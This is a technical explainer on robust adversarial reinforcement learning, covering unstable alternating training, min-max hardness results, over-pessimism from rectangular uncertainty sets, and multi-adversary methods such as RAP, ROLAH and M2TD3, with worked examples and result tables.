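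Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 with no disturbance. The factor is 0.63, so deviations die out and the controller looks sound. When the adversary then trains against this fixed K, it raises L until the factor passes 1, at L ≈ 2.47, and the deviation grows without limit. The adversary's problem has no finite solution here because the worst-case ratio from H-infinity control is above 1. With the weights in this cost, the ratio is about 1.76 at K = −4.6, so a well-chosen disturbance causes about 1.76 units of cost for each unit of penalty on the adversary, and scaling it up always increases the adversary's net gain.

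At K = −6.6 the ratio is about 0.91, and a finite best attack exists. Zhang, Hu and Başar ran 100 adversary updates, which found it at L ≈ −2.56. They then froze the adversary and trained the agent, which this time destabilised the system even with a tiny step size. A frozen adversary produces large disturbances when deviations are large, and the cost function subtracts a penalty for those disturbances. With these numbers, the penalty is about 13.6x² per step, so once K rises above about −3.5, the agent can lower its cost by keeping the deviation large. Its cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. This happened even though both sides had trained thoroughly and followed correct gradients.

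The remedy is to start with a controller whose worst-case ratio is already below 1 and train the adversary to convergence before each small agent update. This procedure provably converges to the equilibrium and keeps the ratio below 1 throughout. If the initial controller is too fragile, its ratio must first be reduced directly. After this preparation, the K = −4.6 example converged even with one update per side. In some cases, however, a good initial controller was not enough when the adversary made several updates but did not fully converge.

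The result shows that alternating updates can fail even when there are no false equilibria. It is weaker evidence of how often they fail on a task like Walker2D. RARL caps the adversary's force, so the disturbance cannot grow without limit as it does here. But a walker's return is not quadratic, and its gradients are noisy, which Zhang, Hu and Başar expect to make instability worse.

Researchers are still working on instability. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) lists instability among RARL's inherent challenges. *UACER* (2025) groups earlier remedies into stability constraints, curricula that gradually strengthen the adversary, and methods that limit how rationally the adversary acts. Its own method averages several estimates of each action's value to steady the learning signal.

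### How hard is the problem in general?

A better algorithm might avoid these problems, so computer scientists have asked how well any algorithm could do. Daskalakis and colleagues considered the modest goal of finding a pair (θ, φ) from which neither side can gain more than ε by moving a short distance. Such a pair always exists if the distance is short enough relative to ε and the smoothness of the function.

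Finding the pair is nevertheless *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method, and it includes computing equilibria of two-player games. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that can query only the function's values and gradients may need exponentially many queries. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single function is far easier, requiring a number of queries proportional to 1/ε.

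Their proof relied on joint constraints, under which one side's permitted choices depend on the other's. RARL has no such constraint, because the limit on the adversary's force is the same for every policy. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each side has its own separate constraints. They also connect the result to cycling. Gradient descent on a single function lowers that function at every step, so it cannot return to an earlier point. When one side descends and the other ascends, there is generally no quantity that falls at every step, so the process can cycle.

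*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves the exponential lower bound on queries for separate constraints. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and the bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computation between queries.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that some difficulty remains even when each side has only one variable. The number of queries any deterministic algorithm needs then grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy takes at least about ten times as many queries. This growth is mild compared with the exponential number of queries needed in many dimensions.

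These worst-case results show that every algorithm fails on some functions, but the return of a simulated walker may not be one of those functions. The results also concern points where both learners come to rest, and at such a point the adversary may not have found the worst case. In the walker example, both slopes are zero only at θ = 0.5 and φ = 0. There the adversary is at the top of the ridge and pushes in mid-stride, which does little harm. The return is 1, although the lowest return for that policy is 0. Even if training did settle, the adversary would still need to find a global minimum, and Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues note that no efficient method can be expected to find one for non-convex functions in general.

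### The best observation adversary solves a decision problem

For a fixed policy with finitely many states, the inner minimisation can be solved exactly. In the merged decision process of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the adversary is the only decision-maker. The state is the agent's true state s, and the adversary's action is a false reading ŝ. The agent acts as if ŝ were true, while the environment transitions from s. A large penalty for readings outside the permitted set B(s) ensures that the best adversary never uses them.

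The adversary faces a reinforcement-learning problem because each reading affects where the agent goes next. A false reading that doesn't reduce the immediate reward may still move the agent one step closer to a trap, so the adversary has to consider the whole future return.

In a small problem, a standard method called policy iteration finds the best adversary. It computes the agent's expected return from every state under the current adversary, switches each state to the reading that leads to the lowest return, and repeats. If a better adversary exists, changing the reading in at least one state will improve the current one, so the method cannot get stuck in a local optimum. A grid with 25 cells and five permitted readings per cell has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible adversaries, but each round of policy iteration compares only 125 options.

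This guarantee requires a table with a separate entry for every state. A walker's postures are continuous, so a neural network has to replace the table. Each of its weights affects many postures, so a change that makes the adversary more harmful in one posture may make it less harmful in another. Gradient training can then stall as it did in the one-dimensional example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe their learned adversary. The adversary is still a strong attack, and it needs no access to the policy's weights.

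The worst case is also hard to find because the adversary's search space is so large. Sun and colleagues point out that the adversary's states and actions both range over the agent's original state space. If the agent sees an 84-by-84 greyscale image, the adversary must choose 7,056 pixel values at every step, whereas an agent playing an Atari game chooses among at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues therefore split the task between a learned "director", which decides how to shift the agent's choice of action, and an "actor", which uses the policy network's gradients to compute an image that causes the shift. They proved that an optimal director yields a strongest adversary, so in principle splitting the task does not weaken the adversary. But the director is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find an optimal one.

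## Why do unlikely disturbances make a policy too cautious?

The lowest return over the adversary set Φ does not depend on how likely each disturbance is, so a disturbance that occurs once in a thousand years counts as much as one that occurs every day.

Suppose a vehicle picks a speed v of at most 10. It earns a reward of v if v plus the strength of the gust is at most 12. Otherwise it tips over and earns 0. Gusts on its route have strengths between 0 and 4, so the best speed is 8, the fastest at which it stays upright in every real gust. If the designer lets the adversary produce gusts of up to 9, the best speed under the max-min objective drops to 3. The vehicle then earns 3 instead of 8 on every real trip and gains no protection, because no gust on its route is stronger than 4.

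| Strongest gust in Φ | Speed chosen | Earnings in real gusts (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9, but 0 in gusts above 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | Any, since all tie at 0 | Depends on the speed |

If gusts above 4 occurred with probability q, a speed of 8 would earn at least 8(1 − q) on average. This is more than 3 when q is below 62.5%, but the max-min objective ranks 3 higher however small q is.

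At every speed, the strongest gust is at least as bad as any other. Whenever Φ contains a disturbance φ₀ with this property, m(θ) equals R(θ, φ₀) for every policy, and max-min training is the same as ordinary training under φ₀ alone. Returns in other conditions don't affect the objective. If two policies both earn 3 in a gust of 9, but one earns 3 on a calm day and the other 5, they have the same objective value. The agent's gradient also comes only from φ₀, so the agent may miss improvements in other conditions that wouldn't lower its worst-case return.

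Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller. If the adversary may set environmental parameters to physically impossible values, the agent has to sacrifice performance in real flight to do better in environments that cannot exist. This assumes that no controller is best in both. They add that the problem can arise even when the true worst case is plausible, if the adversary lingers on implausible disturbances during training.

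Some robust methods still take some account of probability. They start from a nominal model, the designer's best estimate of the transition probabilities, and let the adversary shift it by a limited amount, often measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a step has a 1% chance of failure in the nominal model, a KL budget of 0.1 lets the adversary raise that chance to about 8%. Making the failure certain takes a budget of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use this calculation to show that taking the plain minimum over sampled outcomes exceeds any smaller budget. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that the limit no longer keeps unlikely outcomes from dominating once the budget exceeds log(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero transition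 probability. The robust problem then reduces to a worst-path problem, in which any possible sequence of events counts as if it were certain.

### Plausible steps, implausible sequences

An adversary limited to plausible conditions at each step can still combine them into sequences that would never occur. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, and its chance of falling at each is 1% in normal conditions and 5% in bad ones. If the adversary can make all ten steps bad, the robot stays upright with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it can make at most two steps bad, the probability is 0.99⁸ × 0.95², or 83%. An agent that expects 60% may refuse to walk even when walking is worth the risk.

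A set of transition models is *rectangular* if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. If the set is rectangular, the adversary can pick one mass and length at this step and an unrelated pair at the next, although no real pendulum changes like that.

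In the three-state process from Grand-Clément, giving the adversary more freedom sharply lowers the agent's return. In the original problem, one of the two actions is always good and the adversary chooses which one only once, so an agent with a memory gets 4.3. If the adversary can choose again at every visit, memory doesn't help and the best guaranteed return drops to 2.4. If it can also set the two actions' outcomes separately, it sends both to the bad state, which the original problem ruled out, and the agent gets 0.

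Rectangularity causes over-pessimism only when it lets the adversary combine conditions that exclude one another or rarely coincide. If a damaged foot raises the robot's chance of falling to 5% at every step, for example, the worst conditions do occur together, and 60% is the right figure.

### Why designers use rectangular sets anyway

Rectangular sets make dynamic programming possible. This method computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. If U(s, a) is the set of permitted transition probabilities after action a in state s, the robust version of the calculation is

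v(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′) ] }

The sum is over the possible next states s′. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't change its options in other states, so a program can solve the inner minimum one state at a time. Repeating the calculation brings the values as close as desired to the exact worst case.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extended the method to sets in which the adversary's choices are independent across states but may be linked across actions. Grand-Clément shows that this independence, called rectangularity, is close to the weakest condition under which dynamic programming works and one policy is best from every starting state.

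Without it, computing a fixed policy's worst case can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this even when a single unknown distribution determines the next state whatever the agent does. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even in a problem where evaluating a fixed policy is easy. The objective in that problem also has strict local optima, so gradient methods that reach the best policy in ordinary decision processes can fail.

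These results concern the hardest cases, and some useful sets may be easier. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that a standard hardness proof needs a very large set, and so does not apply to a small ball around the nominal model with one overall limit on the deviation. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lets the agent learn which environment it is in. If the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks to zero in every environment in the set, its long-run average reward is as good as a robust policy can guarantee. But a long-run average ignores losses during learning, which could include the destruction of a robot.

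Rectangular sets also fit data poorly. Suppose a designer estimates 100 parameters, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A ball that contains the true values with 95% probability has a radius of about 11. A box with the same coverage extends about 3.5 from the centre along each axis, but its corners lie about 35 from the centre. If shifting all the parameters together does the most damage, an adversary can therefore shift them about three times as far in the box as in the ball.

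One compromise is to let a few underlying factors drive all the transitions. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, compared a factor-based set with a rectangular set built from the same budget of uncertainty. The factor-based set gave a less pessimistic estimate of the worst case, but the two robust policies performed about equally well in the nominal model, so a less pessimistic estimate doesn't always lead to a less cautious policy.

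Factor models also keep their computational advantage only if rewards do not depend on the next state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that existing non-rectangular models are otherwise incompatible with dynamic programming. Grand-Clément proves that, under this condition, a factor-based set gives every fixed policy the same worst case as the smallest fully rectangular set containing it, so the links between states do not restrain the adversary.

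### Limiting how often conditions can be bad

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, cap the number of times the adversary may depart from the nominal model. They call this coupled uncertainty, because each departure leaves fewer for later. The agent sees each departure after it happens and tracks d, the number the adversary has left. A program works backwards from the final step, computing the value of each state for each d. At every step it compares the case where conditions are normal and d stays the same with the case where they are as bad as the uncertainty set permits and d falls by one. A cap of D multiplies the number of states by D + 1, a modest increase for dropping rectangularity.

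The cap can come from data. If steps go bad independently and the expected number of bad steps is A, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number is at most

A + ⅓ log(1/δ) × [ 1 + √(1 + 18A / log(1/δ)) ]

Suppose each of 100 days has a 5% chance of being bad. Then A is 5, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives 11.6, so the agent can plan for 11 bad days instead of 100. In the ten-step walk, if each step independently has a 5% chance of being bad, more than two steps are bad only about 1% of the time.

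Mannor and colleagues tested the idea on a shop that orders stock for 100 days. An average of 10 customers come on an ordinary day, but in a rush 20 arrive at once. A policy computed with a suitable cap on the number of rushes, such as the expected number, did about as well as one computed from the true rush probability. Policies computed for no rushes, or for a rush every day, did worse. This is direct evidence that a rectangular set can cause over-pessimism, though the problem was small and its rushes really were independent.

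A cap calculated by assuming that bad steps are independent will be too low when something like a storm makes ten steps bad in a row. Once the agent has counted D departures, it plans the rest of its task as if no more could occur, so a cap that is too low makes it least cautious right after a run of bad steps.

The agent must also be able to recognise a departure. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm. Grand-Clément notes that an agent that observes only the sequence of states often cannot tell bad luck from a changed model, and so cannot count departures. If the agent cannot observe departures and the adversary fixes them in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with very simple uncertainty sets, unless only the rewards are uncertain.

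### Limiting how fast conditions can change

Zouitine and colleagues limit the speed of disturbances instead of their frequency. Their adversary controls three physical parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and can move them by a distance of at most L = 0.001 per step. This limit suits gradual changes like wear. They added the limit to M2TD3, a method that trains against the worst physical parameters, and compared the resulting policies on five simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 without the limit gets 1.

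| Training method | Worst slow change | Average over fixed parameters | Worst fixed parameters | Worst fixed parameters, Ant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With limit | 2.90 | 2.91 | 1.02 | −0.06 |
| With limit, agent sees its last state and action | 2.10 | 2.23 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| With limit, agent sees the parameters | 3.07 | 3.12 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

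The limit nearly tripled M2TD3's advantage over ordinary training, both against a slow adversary and on average over fixed parameters. The slow-adversary test used the same limit as training, which favours policies trained with it, but the fixed-parameter test did not favour them in this way. Without the limit, M2TD3 had evidently given up a good deal of return to guard against rapid changes.

The last column shows that the limit can weaken protection against the worst fixed parameters. On Ant, a four-legged robot, training with the limit gave no clear protection, whereas M2TD3 did. A parameter that moves by at most 0.001 per step needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range, so the slow adversary may rarely have reached Ant's worst values during training. The average over all five robots doesn't show this, because the method without extra inputs did better than M2TD3 on the other four.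 Those averages also vary widely between training runs, so the apparent decline from 1.02 to 0.39 could be noise.

### When the set is too narrow

In the vehicle example, making Φ too large and making it too small reduce the reward by very different amounts. If Φ includes gusts up to 5, one more than the real maximum, the vehicle travels at 7 and loses one unit of reward per trip. If Φ includes gusts only up to 3, the vehicle travels at 9 and gets no reward whenever a gust exceeds 3.

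Real disturbances do go beyond what designers plan for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust methods under 273 settings of disturbances to observations, actions, physical parameters and other parts of the task. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both performed markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so a designer can anticipate the right type and still end up with a fragile policy.

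### Sizing the set from data

A designer who has records from the environment where the policy will work can use statistics to set the size of Φ. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build a confidence region, a set that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, and find the policy with the best worst case over it. For example, if a robot slips on 8 of 400 recorded steps, a rough 95% interval for its chance of slipping runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. With four times as many steps and the same rate, the interval shrinks to between 1.3% and 2.7%, so the policy can be less cautious at the same level of confidence.

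The shape of the set can also make a policy too cautious. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds sets of possible action values from samples, using boxes, convex hulls or ellipsoids. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 1 in one sample, and 1 and 5 in another. The smallest box around these samples includes the case where both actions are worth 1, even though one action is worth 5 in each sample. The convex hull contains only mixtures of the two samples. An agent that picks each action half the time has a worst-case value of 1 over the box and 3 over the hull. An ellipsoid can be scaled to cover a chosen share of the probability, so a few extreme samples need not determine its size.

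Observation errors pose a further problem because designers often set the same error limit for every sensor. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show that errors of the same size can have very different effects on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, depending on the sensor. With accurate readings, a trained policy scored 3,548. A constant error of 0.4 in the torso's angle reading barely changed the score, to 3,584, but the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. They therefore give each sensor its own limit, which varies with the robot's state, and aim for the largest set of errors that reduces the policy's return by no more than a chosen amount.

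Chen, Liu and Katz use this set only to examine a finished policy. It would make a poor training set because its size depends on what the policy can withstand. A fragile policy would get a smaller set than a sturdy one, regardless of the errors the real sensors make.

A confidence region accounts for having too few records of the conditions observed, but not for conditions that never appeared in them, and all methods based on data share this limit. For example, a year of records from calm weather gives a precise estimate of calm weather but no information about storms.

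### The case for keeping a wide set

The vehicle's loss from excessive caution looked large because tipping over lost only the trip's earnings. If tipping over also destroyed equipment worth 1,000, average earnings at a speed of 8 would be 8(1 − q) − 1,000q, where q is the probability of a gust above 4. A speed of 3 would then be better once q exceeded about 0.5%. If the equipment were worth a million, the threshold would be about 5 in a million.

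Ruling out such small probabilities takes a lot of data. After n independent trips without a strong gust, the designer can be 95% confident only that q is below about 3/n. Lowering this bound to 0.5% takes about 600 trips, and lowering it to 5 in a million takes about 600,000. Until then, a designer who cannot accept the failure has good reason to keep gusts of up to 9 in Φ, even if nobody has recorded one that strong.

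Another argument is that training against an implausible disturbance can protect a policy from a plausible one that nobody modelled. Pinto and colleagues relied on this when they treated errors in mass and friction as extra forces. Excluding every disturbance from Φ that could not literally occur would remove some of this protection. The argument is weaker for disturbances that resemble no likely modelling error, such as a pendulum whose length changes at every step.

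However, a wide Φ does not guarantee a safe policy. If Φ includes gusts of 12, every speed has a worst case of 0, and the objective no longer favours slow speeds over fast ones. Driving slowly can also be dangerous, for example in an ambulance or when joining a motorway. If the designer can roughly estimate how likely extreme disturbances are, an objective that uses those probabilities can keep these disturbances in Φ without making the policy depend only on them.

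## Do several adversaries or randomised search find the worst case more reliably?

The simplest remedy for a search that gets stuck is to repeat it from other starting points and keep the most harmful result. In the one-dimensional walker example, gradient descent ends in the wrong valley from 46% of starting points, so five independent random starts all end there with probability 0.46⁵, or about 2%. The percentage for a real walker is unknown. If it were 99%, five starts would all miss the right valley 95% of the time, and lowering that figure to 5% would take 299 starts.

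While an agent is still learning, finding the deepest valley once is not enough. In the walker example, the agent's best choice, θ = 0.5, leaves the two valleys equally deep. If there is an adversary at the bottom of each valley, the lower of their two returns is exactly m(θ) as long as both valleys exist. The agent raises θ when the left valley is deeper and lowers it when the right one is, so with small steps it stays near 0.5 instead of cycling. If all the adversaries start in the same valley, the agent cycles again. With five random starts this happens with probability 0.46⁵ + 0.54⁵, or about 7%, over three times the chance of missing the deeper valley at the start. A real policy may have to balance dozens of weaknesses, and the group then needs an adversary near each of them.

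### A population of adversaries

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, introduced Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), which trains a policy against several adversaries. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple when the wind stops. An adversary that picks a random direction at every step doesn't help either, because its gusts cancel out on average. With several adversaries, once the robot has learned to withstand the north wind, another adversary does better by blowing from the south, so the robot has to prepare for both.

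RAP works as follows.

1. Give the agent and n adversaries random starting weights.
2. Before each walk, draw one adversary, with equal chances for all. At every step it adds its own output to the agent's action, up to a quarter of the agent's range.
3. After a batch of walks, update the agent on all of them. Update each adversary only on the walks it took part in, with the rewards negated.
4. Repeat from step 2.

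Nothing in these steps pushes the adversaries apart. They differ only because they start from different random weights and follow noisy gradients. Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to become identical when the agent has a single weakness.

To test for hidden weaknesses, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs. All these adversaries belong to Φ, so each drop in return is a lower bound on the search error behind the training score. Agents trained against three adversaries kept their scores after the swap. This could mean that their adversaries were weaker, since each had trained on about a third of the walks. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and address it with a second test, in which they changed the friction of individual body parts. The table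 gives the average reward over eight such changes and ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The last column is for *domain randomisation*, which draws the robot's mass and friction at random before every walk instead of using an adversary. The population of adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, modestly on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. These results are averages over conditions, so they are evidence that the policies generalise better, but only weak evidence about the worst case.

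More adversaries are not always better. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven on Hopper, and the score rose with up to three adversaries, then tended to fall. They held the total amount of simulation constant, so each of ten adversaries would train on only a tenth of it. They suspect that the agent then learns to exploit undertrained opponents, though they did not establish this. They also say they have no compelling theoretical explanation of why several adversaries help.

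### Training against the worst few

In RAP, a harmless adversary gets as many walks as the most dangerous one. Dong and colleagues changed this in their 2023 method, adversarial herding, whose algorithm they call ROLAH. It keeps m adversaries but trains only with the k most harmful. In the experiments, m was 10 and k was 3. One iteration runs like this:

1. Let the agent walk against each of the ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
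2. Update the three adversaries with the lowest returns, so that they do more harm. Leave the other seven unchanged.
3. Estimate all ten returns again, because the ranking may have changed.
4. Let the agent walk against the three adversaries that are now the most harmful, pool the walks, and update the agent to raise its average return.

The agent maximises the *worst-k objective*, its average return against the k most harmful of m adversaries. If the agent's returns are 20, 30 and 40 against three adversaries and 80 against each of the other seven, the worst-3 objective is 30, the plain minimum is 20, and RAP's average over all ten is 65.

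Dong and colleagues designed the method to correct both errors. Ten adversaries should come closer to the true minimum than one, which would reduce over-optimism. Averaging over three adversaries should keep a single implausible disturbance from determining the policy, which would reduce over-pessimism.

### How many adversaries are enough?

Dong and colleagues support the first claim with two theorems about fixed adversaries, which do not learn. The estimate of a policy's worst case is its lowest return across these adversaries.

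In the first theorem, the distance between two adversaries is the largest difference, over all policies, between the returns they cause. Suppose we build a collection by adding adversaries from Φ that are more than ε from every one already in it, until no more can be added. Every adversary in Φ is then within ε of a member of the collection, so for any policy, the lowest return over the collection exceeds m(θ) by at most ε.

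This part is correct. The theorem also states that the collection has at least r/ε members, where r is the largest distance between any two adversaries in Φ. Dong and colleagues conclude that the number of adversaries needed is about proportional to 1/ε, and Hsu and Pajic repeat this in their slides, *Robust Control via Adversarial Training*. But a lower bound on the size of the collection cannot show that a small collection is enough. The bound is also false in general. If Φ consists of two adversaries at a distance of 1 and ε is 0.1, the collection has two members, but r/ε is ten.

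The number of fixed adversaries needed to estimate every policy's worst case to within ε can grow far faster than 1/ε. Suppose each policy has one weak spot, a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The adversary picks a point in the same cube, and the return is the largest difference between the two points in any coordinate, so the worst case is a return of 0. If ε is 0.1, every possible weak spot must have a fixed adversary within 0.1 of it in each coordinate. One adversary covers at most a small cube with sides of 0.2, so at least 5ᵈ adversaries are needed. That is 5 in one dimension and almost 10 million in ten, although 1/ε is 10 in both cases. In general, the number needed in d dimensions can be of the order of (1/ε)ᵈ.

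The second theorem draws the adversaries at random and asks only for a high probability of success against one fixed policy. Let p be the chance that a single draw lands close enough to the worst adversary to give a return within ε of the minimum. All m draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of failure is at most δ if

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

The number of adversaries needed comes from the same formula as the number of restarts, and it depends heavily on p. Dong and colleagues assume that p is at least a constant times ε. With a constant of 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 29 adversaries. But if the adversary has d parameters and the draws are spread evenly, the chance of landing within a small distance of a particular point shrinks in proportion to εᵈ. With d = 10 and p = ε¹⁰, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁰ adversaries.

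Training also breaks the assumption of a fixed policy. Suppose 29 random adversaries have a 5% chance of giving a bad estimate for any one policy, and the agent could end up with any of 1,000 policies. On average, the estimate will be bad for 50 of them. An agent that trains against those 29 adversaries tends to end up with one of the 50, because a weakness that none of the adversaries exploits doesn't lower its training reward.

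Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions are impractical, since even checking that two adversaries are ε apart is hard. ROLAH therefore uses adversaries that learn, so neither theorem applies to it. For learning adversaries, Dong and colleagues prove that the lowest return any group could force equals the lowest that one adversary could force. Using a group therefore leaves the max-min problem unchanged and can only improve the odds of solving it.

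### The worst-k average when the search succeeds

The claim about over-pessimism runs into a similar equality. Fix a policy θ. The return against any adversary in Φ is at least m(θ), so the average over any k adversaries is at least m(θ) too. If all m adversaries are copies of the worst one, the average is exactly m(θ). The lowest value the adversaries can reach is therefore

min over φ₁, …, φₘ in Φ of [ average of the k lowest R(θ, φᵢ) ] = m(θ)

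for every k from 1 to m. When the worst adversary is unique, the average gets that low only if at least k members of the group coincide with it. With perfect adversaries, the worst-k objective is simply the max-min objective, and it makes the policy just as cautious. The same holds for RAP, where k equals m.

Using several adversaries therefore reduces pessimism only while they differ, which means that some of them have not found the minimum. In the vehicle example, the reward equals the vehicle's speed, but the vehicle tips over and earns nothing if speed plus gust exceeds 12. Real gusts reach 4, but Φ allows 9. Suppose the three most harmful adversaries produce gusts of 9, 4 and 4. A speed of 3 earns 3 against each. A speed of 8 earns nothing against the first and 8 against the other two, an average of 5.3, so the agent chooses 8, which is the best speed for the real route. But the two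 weaker adversaries can still do more harm by producing stronger gusts. Once all three produce gusts of 9, a speed of 8 earns nothing and the agent returns to 3.

Averaging also reduces the influence of plausible disturbances. Suppose one of ten adversaries finds the real gust of 4 while the other nine are stuck at 2. At the top speed of 10, the vehicle tips over against the first and earns 0, but it earns 10 against each of the others, so its average is 9. This beats the 8 it would earn at a speed of 8, so an agent trained with RAP's objective would drive at 10 and tip over in real weather. With k = 3, the average at a speed of 10 is only 6.7, and the agent chooses 8. A small k guards against this mistake, but it also gives an implausible gust more influence, because the worst-k formula doesn't take into account whether a disturbance could occur.

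### ROLAH's experiments

The Walker2D scores given earlier come from 2023 experiments by Dong and colleagues, which also covered two other robots and the ROLAH method. RAP is the method that drew adversaries at random from a group. The table gives the normalised returns against ten newly trained adversaries, with their reported spreads.

| Robot | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
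| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 ± 0.1 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

ROLAH had the highest score on every robot, and its nominal return was also high. Without disturbance it scored 0.95 on Hopper and 0.87 on Half-Cheetah, more than any other method, and it matched RARL at 0.84 on Walker2D.

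The scores appear to be averages over the ten attackers, but a policy's worst case depends on its most harmful attacker, so the wide spreads matter more than usual. If the scores followed a normal distribution with the spreads as standard deviations, the lowest of ten on Hopper would be about 0.62 for ROLAH and 0.69 for RAP, which would reverse their order. ROLAH would keep its lead on the other two robots. The new attackers also learned by gradient steps, so they may have missed worse disturbances, and all the scores may be too high.

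The advantage also depends on the learning algorithm. The scores above come from trust region policy optimisation. Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common way to limit the size of policy updates. On Hopper, RARL's single adversary then did about as well as ROLAH's ten, scoring 0.88 against 0.87. ROLAH still scored higher on Half-Cheetah (0.51 against 0.24) and Walker2D (0.71 against 0.51), but its spreads there were 0.43 and 0.37.

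Dong and colleagues also tried updating all ten adversaries in each iteration instead of the worst three. On Hopper, the score against new attackers fell from 0.84 ± 0.14 to 0.63 ± 0.22, and the nominal return fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The resulting policy could not even withstand the worst adversary it had trained against. This fits the argument about worst-k averages, since ten adversaries that are all updated can converge on the same attack, while updating only three preserves some variety among the other seven. But the agent may also learn less stably when all ten adversaries keep changing, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

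### Searching over a few physical parameters

A group of adversaries covers Φ best when each adversary chooses only a few numbers. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) searched over one to three physical parameters, such as the mass of a pole, which stay constant during each episode. Zouitine and colleagues later combined this method, M2TD3, with a limit on how fast conditions change.

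M2TD3 trains a critic, a network that estimates the return from a state, an action and a setting of the physical parameters. The critic supplies the slope of the return with respect to those parameters, so the method needs no adversary network. It keeps five candidates for the worst setting and proceeds in these steps:

1. Estimate the agent's return for each candidate and pick the lowest.
2. Change the agent's weights to raise this return and, at the same time, move the chosen candidate to lower it. The other four stay where they are.
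3. Replace a candidate with a random draw from the whole range if it has come too close to another, or if it has rarely been the worst.

At first, the training episodes use settings from the whole range, because a critic trained on only part of it could miss the worst setting. Later they use settings near the candidates.

Tanabe and colleagues varied only one to three parameters, so they could check the worst case almost directly. They tried ten values of each parameter, which makes 10, 100 or 1,000 combinations, ran 30 episodes at each combination, and recorded the lowest average. This method does not depend on gradients, but it can miss a narrow dip between grid points, and ten parameters would require ten billion points.

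The table shows what the extra candidates contributed in an experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, where only the pole's mass was uncertain. It gives the mean and standard error of the worst-case return over ten training runs.

| Version | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 |
| Five candidates | 822 ± 113 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 |
| Five, without replacing near-duplicates | 907 ± 88 |
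| Five, without replacing those that were rarely the worst | 541 ± 145 |

Five candidates did no better than one unless the method replaced the idle ones. This suggests that ROLAH's seven unused adversaries may stay close to their random starting weights and contribute little. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between one candidate and five is only about 1.4 standard errors and all the figures come from a single task.

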